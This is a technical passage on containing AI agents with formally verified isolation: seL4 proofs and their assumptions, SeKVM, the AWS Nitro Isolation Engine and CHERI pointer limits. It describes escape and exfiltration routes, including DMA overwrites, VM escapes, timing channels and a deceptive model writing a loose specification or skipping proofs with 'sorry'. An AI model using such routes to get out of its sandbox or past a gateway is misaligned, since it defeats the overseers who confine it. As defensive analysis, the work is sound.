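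The other defect of July 2026 was in this area. On 32-bit Arm, a program could map a page of memory, remove the page table that mapped it, and keep a capability that still described the page as present. If the program then asked the kernel to clean the cache for that page, the processor faulted inside the kernel and the system crashed. Every earlier version had the defect, including verified configurations, and the Foundation rated it critical. Systems built with the two standard seL4 frameworks, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give their components the capabilities needed to cause the crash, but any component with untyped memory could have created a thread that had them.

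Klein and colleagues had concluded that the kernel never crashes, provided the assumptions are true. The discovery does not invalidate their theorem, but a machine running the kernel can still stop.

The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation, but the proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The team justified this assumption by listing conditions and proving each one. Isabelle checked those proofs, but it cannot check whether the list is complete. The Foundation admits that readers have to trust its people on this point.

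### Hardware and DMA

The proofs also assume that the processor works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. The proof about the binary connects to formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets, but Heiser points out that nothing guarantees that a particular chip matches its description. Users depend on the manufacturer's testing for that. A later section covers ways hardware has failed.

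The proof assumes that no device uses DMA to write to memory on its own, or that any device that does so behaves correctly. In the previous section's example, a separate driver controls the network card. If an attacker took over that driver and made the card overwrite the kernel, the integrity theorem would not apply, because it covers only writes by the processor. The Foundation says that drivers for DMA devices "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to carry over. On some architectures, a driver can also halt the machine by writing to a read-only hardware register, so those drivers must be verified too, or a verified component must check their writes.

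Some researchers have started verifying device drivers. Gus O'Hanley of Galois, a formal methods company, describes in the summit abstracts how his team verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C. The team had to reconstruct a model of the device from Intel's datasheet and replace seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. Datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, as Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney notes in the same collection, so a proof that relies on one can inherit its errors. His group instead extracts the device's specification from the design files of an open-source chip, which works only where such files are available.

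The usual alternative is an IOMMU that restricts the card to a few pages of memory. seL4 supports this on several platforms, but none of the verified configurations covers it.

### Channels missing from the model

The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel. The Foundation says it does not. The proof covers storage channels, meaning values the kernel keeps in memory or registers, but not timing channels, which a later section discusses. If a secret affects only how long an operation takes, a program with a clock may be able to distinguish two runs that are identical in the model.

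The seL4 Foundation advises worrying about the proof's other assumptions before the tools that check it, and the record supports this advice. Isabelle, the proof checker, keeps the code that has to be correct small, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The tools that connect the C code to the binary include two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the Foundation says provide less assurance.

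### Reading a conditional theorem

Take a specific breach: the agent from the previous section sends data to an address that is not on the gateway's list. Call this event B, and write A₁, …, Aₙ for the assumptions. If every assumption is true, the theorems exclude certain routes to B, such as the agent writing directly to the driver's memory. So if B happens, either some assumption was false or the agent used a route that the theorems never excluded, for instance a bug in the gateway's code for reading requests. Write E for a breach by a route of that kind. Then:

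P(B) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false) + P(E)

The sum is an upper limit because a false assumption does not always lead to a breach, and because the sum double-counts cases in which two assumptions fail together. Unlike the calculation for two strong links, it does not require the failures to be independent. But the result is much less favorable, because a single false assumption may be enough for a breach, so the probabilities are added instead of multiplied.

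Suppose, for illustration, that there are six assumptions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and that P(E) is 1 in 100. The limit is then 0.016. E contributes 0.01 of that, so eliminating all doubt about the kernel would only lower the limit to 0.01. This method could show that a system met Walske's figure of one in a million per accident only if all seven terms added up to less than that figure.

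The proof gives no value for any of the terms. It shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and it would be valid even if the assumptions were unrealistic. The terms also aren't ordinary failure rates. The cache defect occurred whenever a program carried out the right steps, rather than at random, so the chance of a crash depended on whether an attacker knew those steps. Testers can estimate a strong link's failure rate by repeated trials because a fire isn't deliberately aimed at the link's weakest point. P(E) is even harder to estimate because it depends on the gateway's code, the list of approved addresses and the attacker's skill, none of which appears in the proof.

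The model certainly leaves out some information channels, so the assumption that it includes them all fails with probability 1. The formula is therefore not useful if B means any leak at all. It is informative only if B means a leak through a channel that the model includes.

The probabilities also change as people search for defects. For the seL4 Foundation's release of version 17.0.0, developers audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in this release. Each fix makes the assumptions more credible, but the number of recent finds suggests that these parts of the kernel had received too little scrutiny for their importance.

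### Which versions have which proofs

seL4 is verified only in particular builds for particular processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* (May 2026) with later announcements and Trustworthy Systems' list of binary proofs. A dash means that none of these sources lists a completed proof.

| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code | Initial setup of capabilities | Verified with virtual machines |
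|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arm 32-bit, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Arm 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes (2026) | – | – | Yes |
| RISC-V 64-bit | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Intel/AMD 64-bit | Yes, without the fast path | – | – | – | – | No |
| Real-time variant, RISC-V 64-bit | Yes (2026) | – | – | – | – | No |
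| Real-time variant, Arm | In progress | – | – | – | – | – |
| Several cores, any processor | In progress, due in 2028 | – | – | – | – | – |
| IOMMU, any processor | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The fast path is a shortcut in the kernel for the most common messages between programs. The first row describes one board, the Sabre Lite. Another 32-bit Arm build, which supports floating-point arithmetic, has only the proof in the first column.

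The most important change is on 64-bit Arm, which Arm calls AArch64. In March 2026, Heiser still listed confidentiality as missing there, and several status pages kept describing the security proofs as in progress. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, has since finished them. The AArch64 version is now the only one with all three main proofs that can also run a guest operating system such as Linux, which the agent example requires. But its users still have to trust the compiler. Version 16.0.0 of seL4 had to work around an error in GCC 14.2, a widely used compiler, that affected a system call on RISC-V.

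seL4's support for virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors has no proof, and serious bugs have been found in it. The July release notes describe an escape that required an attacker to control both the guest operating system and its virtual machine monitor, the ordinary program that supplies the guest with devices. The attacker could then make the kernel jump to a chosen address and run the attacker's code with full privilege. Heiser counts it as a strength of seL4's design that a monitor cannot break isolation, but this did not hold for versions 13 to 15 on Intel's virtualization hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports an earlier fix for a bug in the same part of the code, which could crash the kernel and had been there since version 4.0.0.

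The proof assumes that nothing interrupts a kernel call. This assumption can fail on multicore machines, because when two cores run the kernel at once, one may change a record while the other is reading it. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, calls seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel but adds in a footnote, "only when running on a single core". Proofcraft's workaround is a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel and the copies divide up the machine's memory. Most of the existing proof can then, in principle, apply to each copy. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules this work to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, an operator who wants the proved guarantees has to leave all but one core of a server idle. The accelerators that an AI model needs raise separate difficulties, covered in a later section.

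The real-time variant limits how much processor time each program may use, so an urgent task can rely on its share. Proofcraft has finished the correctness proof for RISC-V and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm. According to both the roadmap and Heiser, the work should end in 2027. To guarantee that an urgent task meets its deadline, engineers also need to know the longest time any kernel call can take. Researchers first worked this out in 2011, but Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, reports that their analysis had become unusable by about 2017. Its tool had no maintainers, and there were no reliable figures for how long each instruction takes. Sillitoe is rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V.

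### From a verified kernel to a verified system

The integrity theorem assumes that the system starts in a state that respects the policy. To create that state, a developer can describe every object and capability in a language called capDL, and a program called the system initializer reads the description at boot and sets up the machine to match. The seL4 team has proved for the Sabre Lite board that the resulting state matches the description.

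The description can still be wrong. If a developer accidentally gives the agent write access to the Outgoing page, the agent can bypass the gateway even though every theorem still holds. Frameworks such as Microkit reduce this risk by letting developers describe programs and the channels between them, so developers never handle individual capabilities.

Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it leaves file systems, networking and drivers to other programs. Each of these programs needs its own argument for correctness, but only for the guarantees that depend on it. A faulty file system that serves only the agent can corrupt only the agent's files, while a fault in the gateway can defeat the purpose of the arrangement.

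Isolation helps because developers can replace large services with small ones. Heiser's example is a LionsOS Ethernet driver with 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, with an IOMMU to limit what the device can reach, but then the operator relies on the IOMMU, which no seL4 proof covers. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

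A system built from correct parts may still be incorrect. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, warned in her keynote at the 2026 seL4 summit that a system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved. The gateway in the previous section that reads an address twice is a small example.

### The cost of extending the proofs

The gaps in the table mostly reflect how much work it takes to fill them. When Proofcraft extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm, it had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in physical registers after the kernel has switched to another program. According to Ryan Barry, who works on these proofs, this required new proof techniques. The real-time variant changed so much of the kernel that verifying it took years.

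If verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, as Heiser reports, then dividing a system of size n into k equal pieces should reduce the effort from about n² to k × (n/k)², or n²/k. Ten pieces would need a tenth of the work. Heiser considers this very optimistic, because the pieces also need specifications for how they interact. Division also does little for seL4 itself, whose functions depend heavily on one another. It is better suited to services such as drivers and gateways, which seL4 already isolates from one another.

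Proofcraft is also automating the transfer of existing proofs to new boards, so that users won't need a verification expert for each board. Having AI models write the proofs might lower the cost of verification even more.

### Proofs written by AI models

The system with the best published result on a large seL4 benchmark so far comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. The system, known as Stepwise, writes a proof one step at a time. At each point Isabelle displays the proof state, which consists of the goals that remain and the facts available for reaching them. The search then proceeds as follows:

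1. A small language model reads the proof state and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If it rejects a step, a set of simple rules tries to repair it, for example by replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with the closest real one.
3. Other tools discard states that duplicate earlier ones or contain a goal with a counterexample, since no further steps could prove a false goal.
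4. The program ranks the remaining states by how probable the model considered the steps that led to them, averaged over the length of the proof, and continues from the best.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, an older automatic prover called Sledgehammer tries to finish from the 16 most promising states.

He and colleagues trained the model on about 182,000 pairs of proof states and next steps from existing seL4 proofs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, Stepwise proved 77.6 percent of the theorems in the three test sets, compared with 40.3 percent for Sledgehammer alone. On a set drawn from parts of the project not used in training, Stepwise proved 69.8 percent.

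These percentages overstate how close the task is to finished, because many of the theorems are short. The theorems that Stepwise proved account for only 36.2 percent of the lines in the human proofs. Stepwise proved about 20 percent of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Using a simulation in which people began each proof and the machine completed it, He and colleagues estimate that people would have about 80 percent less to write. That estimate assumes that the people's opening lines are correct and that every line is equally difficult.

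The benchmark also leaves out a large part of the job, because human experts had already stated each theorem and broken the overall proof into lemmas of a manageable size. For a new kernel feature, someone would first have to find the right invariants. But Stepwise's small model is not the limit of what AI can do. The Stepwise paper suggests having a much larger model do the planning and using the small one for individual steps.

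A second system, AutoReal, also uses a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Its developers trained it to explain the reasoning behind each proof step as well as produce the step, and they give it relevant context from the surrounding proof project. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from parts of the seL4 proof that the project marks as important, compared with 27.06 percent for earlier attempts. It also proved 53.88 percent of 451 theorems from three other security-related projects. The two systems were tested on different theorems, so their scores do not show which one is better.

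The models in both systems invent things. When Stepwise failed to prove a theorem, about 61 percent of the errors came from references to lemmas, methods or constants that did not exist. Such errors would rule out a language model for most uses, but here they only waste computing time, because Isabelle accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This holds even if the steps come from an unreliable or deceptive model. People still have to make sure that the system has not changed the theorem or its definitions, or used "sorry", Isabelle's keyword for skipping a proof. A simple program can check for both.

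Nothing similar protects against a wrong specification. Trustworthy Systems warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Suppose a model writes both the gateway's specification and its proof, and the specification allows any address that begins with an approved name. If "payments" is approved, "payments-backup", which an attacker has registered, also passes. Isabelle will accept the proof, and the gateway will pass the attacker anything the agent sends to that address.

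Heiser argues that no proof can fully close the gap between a specification and what people expect of a system, because those expectations are informal. Developers can narrow it by proving further properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality, and by testing whether the system does what its users had in mind. This is partly why the seL4 project still tests verified code. If AI models make proofs easy to produce, more of the remaining work will be reading specifications, and a person who accepts a specification from an untrusted model has to read it about as suspiciously as they would have read the code.

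## Verified hypervisors and the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Almost none of the software that an AI agent uses can run directly on seL4. Python interpreters, web browsers and compilers expect an operating system such as Linux, which is why the earlier example put Linux in a virtual machine. Hypervisors normally work this way, and the *Traditional virtualization primer* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains that each guest is a complete operating system. The operator can therefore keep existing software without dividing it into components that each need a policy. However, the isolation is coarser, because the hypervisor separates only whole virtual machines and relies on each guest's kernel to separate the programs inside it.

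### Second-stage address translation

An ordinary operating system is designed to manage its own page tables. If a guest's page tables mapped directly to physical memory, a hostile guest could give itself access to the whole machine. Processors built for virtualization therefore translate each address twice. The guest's kernel maintains the first-stage tables, which convert a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address. The hypervisor maintains the second-stage tables, which convert that result into an actual physical address.

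Suppose a program in the guest reads from page 40. The guest's table maps page 40 to guest page 1, and the second-stage table maps guest page 1 to physical page 902. If S₁ and S₂ stand for the two tables, a program that uses page v reaches physical page S₂(S₁(v)). An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can change S₁, but the program still reaches only pages listed in S₂. Two virtual machines therefore cannot reach each other's memory if their second-stage tables have no physical page in common. The pages that hold the second-stage tables must also not appear in any guest's second-stage table. If S₂ has no entry for an address, the processor stops the access and hands control to the hypervisor.

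Arm processors enforce this with three privilege levels. Programs run at EL0, operating system kernels at EL1 and the hypervisor at EL2, and only code at EL2 can change the second-stage tables.

The barrier thus depends on a small amount of data, but a conventional hypervisor has a very large body of code that could corrupt that data. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and the Linux kernel together have more than two million lines of code, according to *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). An attacker who exploits a flaw in that code may gain access to every guest's data.

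### CertiKOS and several cores

The completed seL4 proofs cover a single core, but cloud servers have dozens. CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University, was an important step towards closing this gap. Its developers proved that 6,500 lines of code match their specification when several cores run the kernel at once. Li and colleagues put the effort at three person-years.

The developers reason about one core at a time and model the other cores as an environment that can change shared data at any moment, within stated rules. The argument therefore has the same form regardless of the number of cores. They also proved that the kernel has no data races, meaning that no core changes shared data while another is using it. Locks prevent these races and let the developers treat a long sequence of operations on locked data as one step in the proof.

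But software locks don't constrain the circuit that translates addresses. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a faulty function for updating a second-stage table. Suppose the hypervisor wants to give virtual machine N the free physical page 500. The function first enters page 501, which holds virtual machine M's secrets, and immediately corrects the entry to 500. It holds the lock until the entry is correct, so no other hypervisor code can read the wrong one. But if N is running on another core at that moment, the processor may use the wrong entry and let N read M's page. A proof that compares only the states before and after the function runs would not detect this error.

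Li and colleagues catch this kind of mistake by listing every value another core could observe during an update. The list is (no entry, 500) for the correct function and (no entry, 501, 500) for the faulty one. They require the code's list to be contained in the specification's list, which is (no entry, 500), so the faulty function fails. The CertiKOS proof did not need such a rule because CertiKOS does not let untrusted programs share page tables across cores in this way, but a hypervisor for ordinary multicore guests needs one.

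### SeKVM

Li and colleagues split KVM in two so that they had to verify only a small part of it, and called the result SeKVM. Verifying that part's 3,800 lines took two person-years. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, two million lines would take more than a thousand person-years. The verified part, KCore, has 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, plus a cryptographic library that others had already verified. It runs at EL2 and controls the second-stage tables. Everything else, including the host's Linux kernel, became KServ, which runs at EL1 behind a second-stage table of its own.

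KServ still does most of the work. When a virtual machine uses an address that has no physical memory behind it yet, the two parts handle the request as follows:

1. The processor finds no entry in the second-stage table and hands control to KCore.
2. KCore saves the virtual machine's registers in private memory, so that KServ cannot read them, and switches to KServ.
3. KServ chooses a free page and asks KCore to assign it to the virtual machine.
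4. KCore checks that the page does not belong to KCore or another virtual machine, and that no device assigned to KServ or another virtual machine can reach it by DMA.
5. KCore removes the page from KServ's table, clears any outdated translations from the TLB and adds the page to the virtual machine's table.
6. KCore restores the registers and the virtual machine continues.

If KServ picks a page it doesn't own, KCore rejects the request. When a virtual machine gives up a page, KCore overwrites it with zeros before KServ can reuse it. KCore also flushes the zeros from the cache to main memory, because a program that bypassed the cache might otherwise read the old data.

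Like the equipment in front of a strong link, KServ can be left out of the safety argument because it cannot cause the harm in question by itself. It still decides when each virtual machine runs, so an attacker who controls KServ can stop a virtual machine from running at all. The proof shows that virtual machines' data is protected but does not guarantee that they get any processor time.

The proof uses Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle, and divides KCore into 34 layers, each of which relies only on the specifications of the layers below. It covers the assembly code, which the seL4 proofs leave out. A companion paper, *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (2021), extends the hardware model to shared page tables, the TLB and caches. In July 2026, the seL4 project had to fix defects in its handling of caches and address translation. The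 companion paper also reports proofs for Linux 4.18 and 5.4, and only a modest slowdown compared with ordinary KVM.

At the top layer, Li and colleagues proved that noninterference holds however KServ and the virtual machines behave. This step exposed most of the bugs they found in their first version of KCore, whose code matched an insecure specification.

Strict noninterference would also have ruled out normal networking. When a virtual machine sends encrypted data through KServ's network driver, different secrets produce different encrypted bytes, so KServ can distinguish two runs even though it cannot decrypt the data. The proof therefore replaces data that a virtual machine shares intentionally with a number that depends only on the recipient's own state. Any remaining difference between the two runs is an unintended leak.

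The theorem therefore holds only if guest virtual machines encrypt what they send and never reveal their own secrets, even by accident. The proof does not cover an agent that copies a password into an unencrypted message, or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets indirectly, for instance from timing. Li and colleagues also trust the compiler, the hardware and the machine's initial state.

### How the Nitro Isolation Engine divides the work

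SeKVM was a research prototype. AWS has since put a similar design into commercial service, and Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, credits seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations. Since 2017, the Nitro Hypervisor has separated customers' virtual machines on EC2, AWS's service for renting them. It also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and it was not designed with verification in mind.

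AWS's engineers moved the code that enforces isolation into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The Nitro Hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources and decides what runs when, but it no longer has the privilege to access a guest's memory or registers, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. The Isolation Engine runs beneath the hypervisor and controls the second-stage tables. Amazon Science calls the engine a separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal component that enforces isolation but leaves all resource decisions to other software.

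Suppose the Nitro Hypervisor needs to assign a new virtual machine a page of memory that another customer used earlier. It cannot edit the second-stage table, so it makes a hypercall, a request to a more privileged layer, much like a system call to a kernel. The Isolation Engine checks the page and must reject the request if another guest is still using it for private data. Otherwise, the hypervisor could expose one customer's memory to another, and the confidentiality theorem would be false. If the page is free, the engine erases the old contents before the new guest can use it, adds the page to the guest's table and returns control to the hypervisor. An attacker who took over the Nitro Hypervisor could make any request, but the engine would still apply these checks.

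Amazon Science shows the formal specification of a simpler request from a guest. A virtual machine can have several virtual processors, and a hypercall named PSCI_CPU_ON turns one on. A virtual processor that asks to turn itself on must already be on to make the request, so the specification requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement is more demanding because it rules out a function that returns the right code but also alters another guest's registers. Even this trivial case needs a long formula, partly because the engine must pass several other error checks first.

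### What AWS proved

AWS states four results about the verified operations:

- **Functional correctness:** each operation does exactly what its specification requires.
- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory it is meant to use.
- **No runtime errors:** the code never reaches a state in which Rust would halt the program.
- **Confidentiality and integrity:** no one without authorization can read or change a guest's private data.

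AWS's researchers obtained the first three together. They wrote a contract for each function, with a precondition P that must hold before the function runs and a postcondition Q that must hold afterwards. They then proved that each function, started in any state satisfying P, finishes without error in a state satisfying Q.

To prove such a contract, the researchers work backwards through the code to calculate the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees Q, and then show that P implies it. If the function adds two 64-bit numbers x and y, for example, the weakest precondition includes x + y < 2⁶⁴, so that the sum fits in 64 bits. P implies this if it guarantees that x and y are both below 2⁶³. The researchers check every operation in the function this way, using Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant also used to verify seL4.

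Rust has features that are hard to describe mathematically, so AWS wrote the engine in a restricted version called μRust, whose meaning it defined in Isabelle. The contracts use separation logic, a notation that specifies which parts of memory a piece of code uses. The code leaves everything else unchanged, so a proof about one function remains valid however much other memory the machine has.

The confidentiality proof establishes a form of noninterference that, like SeKVM's, exempts information the rules allow to leave a guest. The integrity proof shows that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

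The engine runs on the Graviton5 processor, which has 192 cores. Mulligan reports that AWS used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks and similar mechanisms that coordinate the cores. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) explains that Verus automatically checks Rust code against a mathematical specification. Amazon Science leaves concurrent code for a later post, so its account does not explain how these proofs connect to the main proof in Isabelle. The faulty table update above illustrates why that connection is important on a machine with so many cores.

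Mulligan's December 2025 announcement put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines. Amazon Science gave a figure of 330,000 lines when the engine became generally available with Amazon's M9g and M9gd virtual machines. *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd* (Wheatley, 2026) dates that launch to 10 June 2026. The engine is always on for Graviton5 customers. Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* lists three American regions and Frankfurt as the first locations.

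The line count is a poor guide to how much of the engine AWS has verified. According to the Amazon article *Isabelle/HOL*, much of the count comes from specifications, including a description of the Graviton5 architecture.

### Operations not yet covered

Mulligan's announcement claimed functional correctness "for all operations". Later accounts are narrower. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, limits the verification to the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. In an abstract for a 2026 conference, Chong, Dockins and colleagues give the most precise list:

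| Part of the engine | What it does | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Core management of virtual machines | Creates virtual machines and assigns memory to them | Yes |
| Guest power management | Turns virtual processors on and off | Yes |
| Utility hypercalls | Various small services | Several |
| Abort handling | Responds when a guest's memory access fails or the hardware reports an error | Partly |
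| PCI device management | Manages devices such as network cards and disks | Not yet |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Delivers signals from devices and timers to the right guest | Not yet |

The proof grew by 70,000 lines between the December announcement and the June launch, so its coverage is unlikely to have shrunk. The earlier wording was probably too broad.

Device management is probably the most important gap, because a device that uses DMA could bypass a guest's second-stage table. SeKVM's proof covers the SMMU tables that prevent this. AWS reduces the risk differently, by running its storage and network software on separate hardware instead of on the processors that customers use. But a device can still reach a guest's memory, and unverified code in the engine helps control which memory each device can reach.

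Unverified code also matters more in the engine than it would in the Nitro Hypervisor. The engine checks the hypervisor's requests even if the hypervisor has a bug, but a bug in the engine's own unverified interrupt handling would be in the component that has access to every guest. Rust's compiler rules out many of the memory errors that would make such a bug dangerous, but not logic errors, such as connecting a device to the wrong guest.

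AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proof covers only the core operations of one component. SeKVM shows why this can be enough to protect data, provided the unprivileged component cannot access a guest except through the verified one.

### The compiler, the hardware and outside review

Saidi acknowledges that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. On two processor types, seL4's check of the compiled binary removes the need to trust the compiler, but users of the Isolation Engine still have to trust the Rust compiler.

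As with seL4, the model may differ from the real machine. AWS's engineers generate runnable programs from their specifications and use them to test whether the real system behaves the same way. These tests can reveal mismatches but cannot prove that there are none.

Outsiders have only limited means of checking any of this. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the set of Isabelle tools behind the proof, so anyone can examine the method. AWS's researchers also taught a tutorial at a 2026 programming languages conference, where participants worked on examples from the project (PLDI, 2026). A presentation by Wilson (2026), *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes a white paper on the engine as open for public review. At the June launch, however, Saidi wrote only that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, and gave no date. The security company NCC Group reviewed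 the Nitro System in 2023, before the engine existed.

An ordinary laptop could check the proof in half an hour when it had about 250,000 lines, according to *Isabelle/HOL*, so computing power does not prevent independent checking. If AWS released the proof files, an outside expert could quickly confirm that the theorems follow from the assumptions, then focus on whether the specifications and assumptions make sense. Anyone can already do this for seL4. Until the files are released, customers have to trust AWS on both points, although the researchers have reputations to lose and have described their methods in some detail.

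### Sharing cores and caches between customers

None of AWS's four results addresses timing. Two virtual machines that share a cache may be able to learn about each other from how long memory accesses take, even if the second-stage tables are perfect. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how AWS limits this risk through its rules for assigning hardware.

On most types of virtual machine, AWS reserves whole processor cores for one customer, even when the cores are idle, for as long as the virtual machine stays on a server. Each core has its own small, fast level 1 and level 2 caches, so customers do not share those either. AWS also never merges identical memory pages from different customers, which some hypervisors do to save memory.

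There are exceptions:

- Cheaper "burstable" virtual machines can take turns on the same core, though never at the same time. The Nitro Hypervisor clears the core's internal state before each switch.
- Older A1 virtual machines share a level 2 cache, because on that processor it serves several cores.
- Some sizes of virtual machine can share parts of the larger level 3 cache, though not simultaneously. Customers can inspect the processor layout to find out whether theirs does. On a typical Intel server with two processors, a virtual machine half the maximum size fills one processor and has its level 3 cache to itself.

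AWS states that this design rules out attacks that depend on sharing a core or its private caches. This is a strong defense because most processor side-channel attacks so far have needed one or the other, but it does not extend to the level 3 cache. It also relies on the Nitro Hypervisor, which assigns cores on instructions from a separate controller. AWS deliberately left such decisions out of the Isolation Engine, the software covered by the isolation proof, so a mistake in assigning cores could put two customers on the same core without violating any of the theorems.

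Customers who want more separation can pay for a Dedicated Host, a server that runs only their own virtual machines. This removes other customers as a threat. But a customer running an AI agent may most need to protect its own virtual machines, such as one that holds the company's passwords, and on a Dedicated Host these could run on the same server as the agent.

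## CHERI processors, which enforce limits on every pointer

The barriers described so far separate whole programs or virtual machines. Inside a program, every part can normally reach all of the program's memory, so the gateway in the seL4 example loses its secret key if an attacker exploits a bug in the code that reads requests. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a set of extensions to a processor's instructions that the University of Cambridge and SRI International have developed since 2010. It adds barriers inside the program by attaching limits to every pointer, the value a program uses to find a piece of data in memory.

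CHERI mainly targets memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports that these bugs account for around 70 percent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes in its security updates.

### The parts of a CHERI capability

An ordinary pointer on a 64-bit processor is only a number, the address of the data. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which is twice as long and has one extra bit that programs cannot address. Morello, an experimental processor from Arm, uses this layout:

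| Part | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 bits | The location the pointer currently refers to |
| Bounds | 31 bits, plus 56 shared with the address | The lowest and highest addresses the pointer may reach |
| Permissions | 18 bits | Whether the pointer may load data, store data, run code and so on |
| Object type | 15 bits | A label for sealed capabilities, explained below |
| Tag | 1 bit, stored separately | Whether this is a valid capability |

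The processor keeps one tag for each 16-byte unit of memory. Capability instructions preserve the tag, but any ordinary write to those 16 bytes clears it, and a capability without a tag is just data. seL4 prevents forgery by keeping capabilities in the kernel's memory, whereas CHERI capabilities can sit in the program's own memory because the program cannot set the tag.

Two full 64-bit bounds would make the capability much longer, so Morello compresses them. The bounds of a small buffer are exact to the byte, but those of a large buffer can only have certain sizes and starting points. The software that hands out memory has to leave padding around large buffers, or a capability might also cover part of the next buffer.

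### Reading past a buffer

Suppose a program stores incoming requests in a 64-byte buffer at addresses 1000 to 1063, and a secret key begins at address 1064. An attacker sends a short request that claims to be 96 bytes long, and a faulty routine sends back 96 bytes starting at address 1000. On an ordinary processor, the last 32 bytes come from the key. The page tables do not prevent this because the buffer and the key belong to the same program and may even lie in the same 4-kilobyte block.

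On a CHERI processor, the routine's pointer has a base of 1000, a length of 64 and permission to load data. To load n bytes from address a, the processor requires a tag, the load permission, an unsealed capability and

base ≤ a and a + n ≤ base + length.

Reading the last byte of the buffer passes the bounds check, because 1063 + 1 = 1064. Reading the next byte fails, because 1064 + 1 = 1065, and the processor raises an exception before it loads anything. The operating system then normally stops the program. Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues (2020) work through a similar case in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, with a four-byte number next to a key. Their program only needs to be recompiled.

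Now suppose the attacker controls the code itself and tries to widen the bounds to 96 bytes:

- The code can use the instruction that sets bounds. The processor compares the request with the existing bounds and, depending on the version of CHERI, either raises an exception or returns a result without a tag.
- The code can store the capability in memory and overwrite its length with an ordinary write. The new bits may be exactly right, but the write clears the tag, so the next attempt to use the pointer fails.
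- The code can assemble the bits of a suitable capability from scratch. Those bits never had a tag, so this fails in the same way.

Repeating these attempts does not help an attacker, because the check gives the same result every time. The designers of resettable strong links had to allow for weeks of random guesses at the pattern, but CHERI has no pattern to guess.

The same limits help catch mistakes in privileged code. When a program asks the kernel to put data into a buffer, an ordinary kernel writes with its own authority, which covers all of the program's memory. A CHERI kernel can write through the capability that the program supplied, so a length that is too large causes an exception instead of overwriting the program's other data.

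### Rights that can only shrink

When the machine starts, the processor provides a capability for everything. The operating system and other software then derive smaller ones for each program, buffer and variable. The rule that a derived capability never has more rights than the original is called monotonicity. For two capabilities c and c′, write c′ ≤ c if one of these holds:

- c′ and c are identical.
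- c′ has no tag.
- Both are tagged and unsealed, the bounds of c′ lie within those of c, and c′ has no permission that c lacks.

Leaving sealing aside for the moment, every capability that an instruction derives from c must be ≤ c.

This rule alone does not say what a hostile program can reach, because a program may use one capability to load another from memory. Bauereiss and colleagues therefore define the set of reachable capabilities. It starts with those in the program's registers. It also includes any capability that a reachable one gives permission to load, and anything the program could derive from these. If Reach(s) is this set in state s, and the program runs any number of instructions that take the machine to state s′, then

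Reach(s′) ⊆ Reach(s),

until control passes to another compartment or to the code that handles exceptions.

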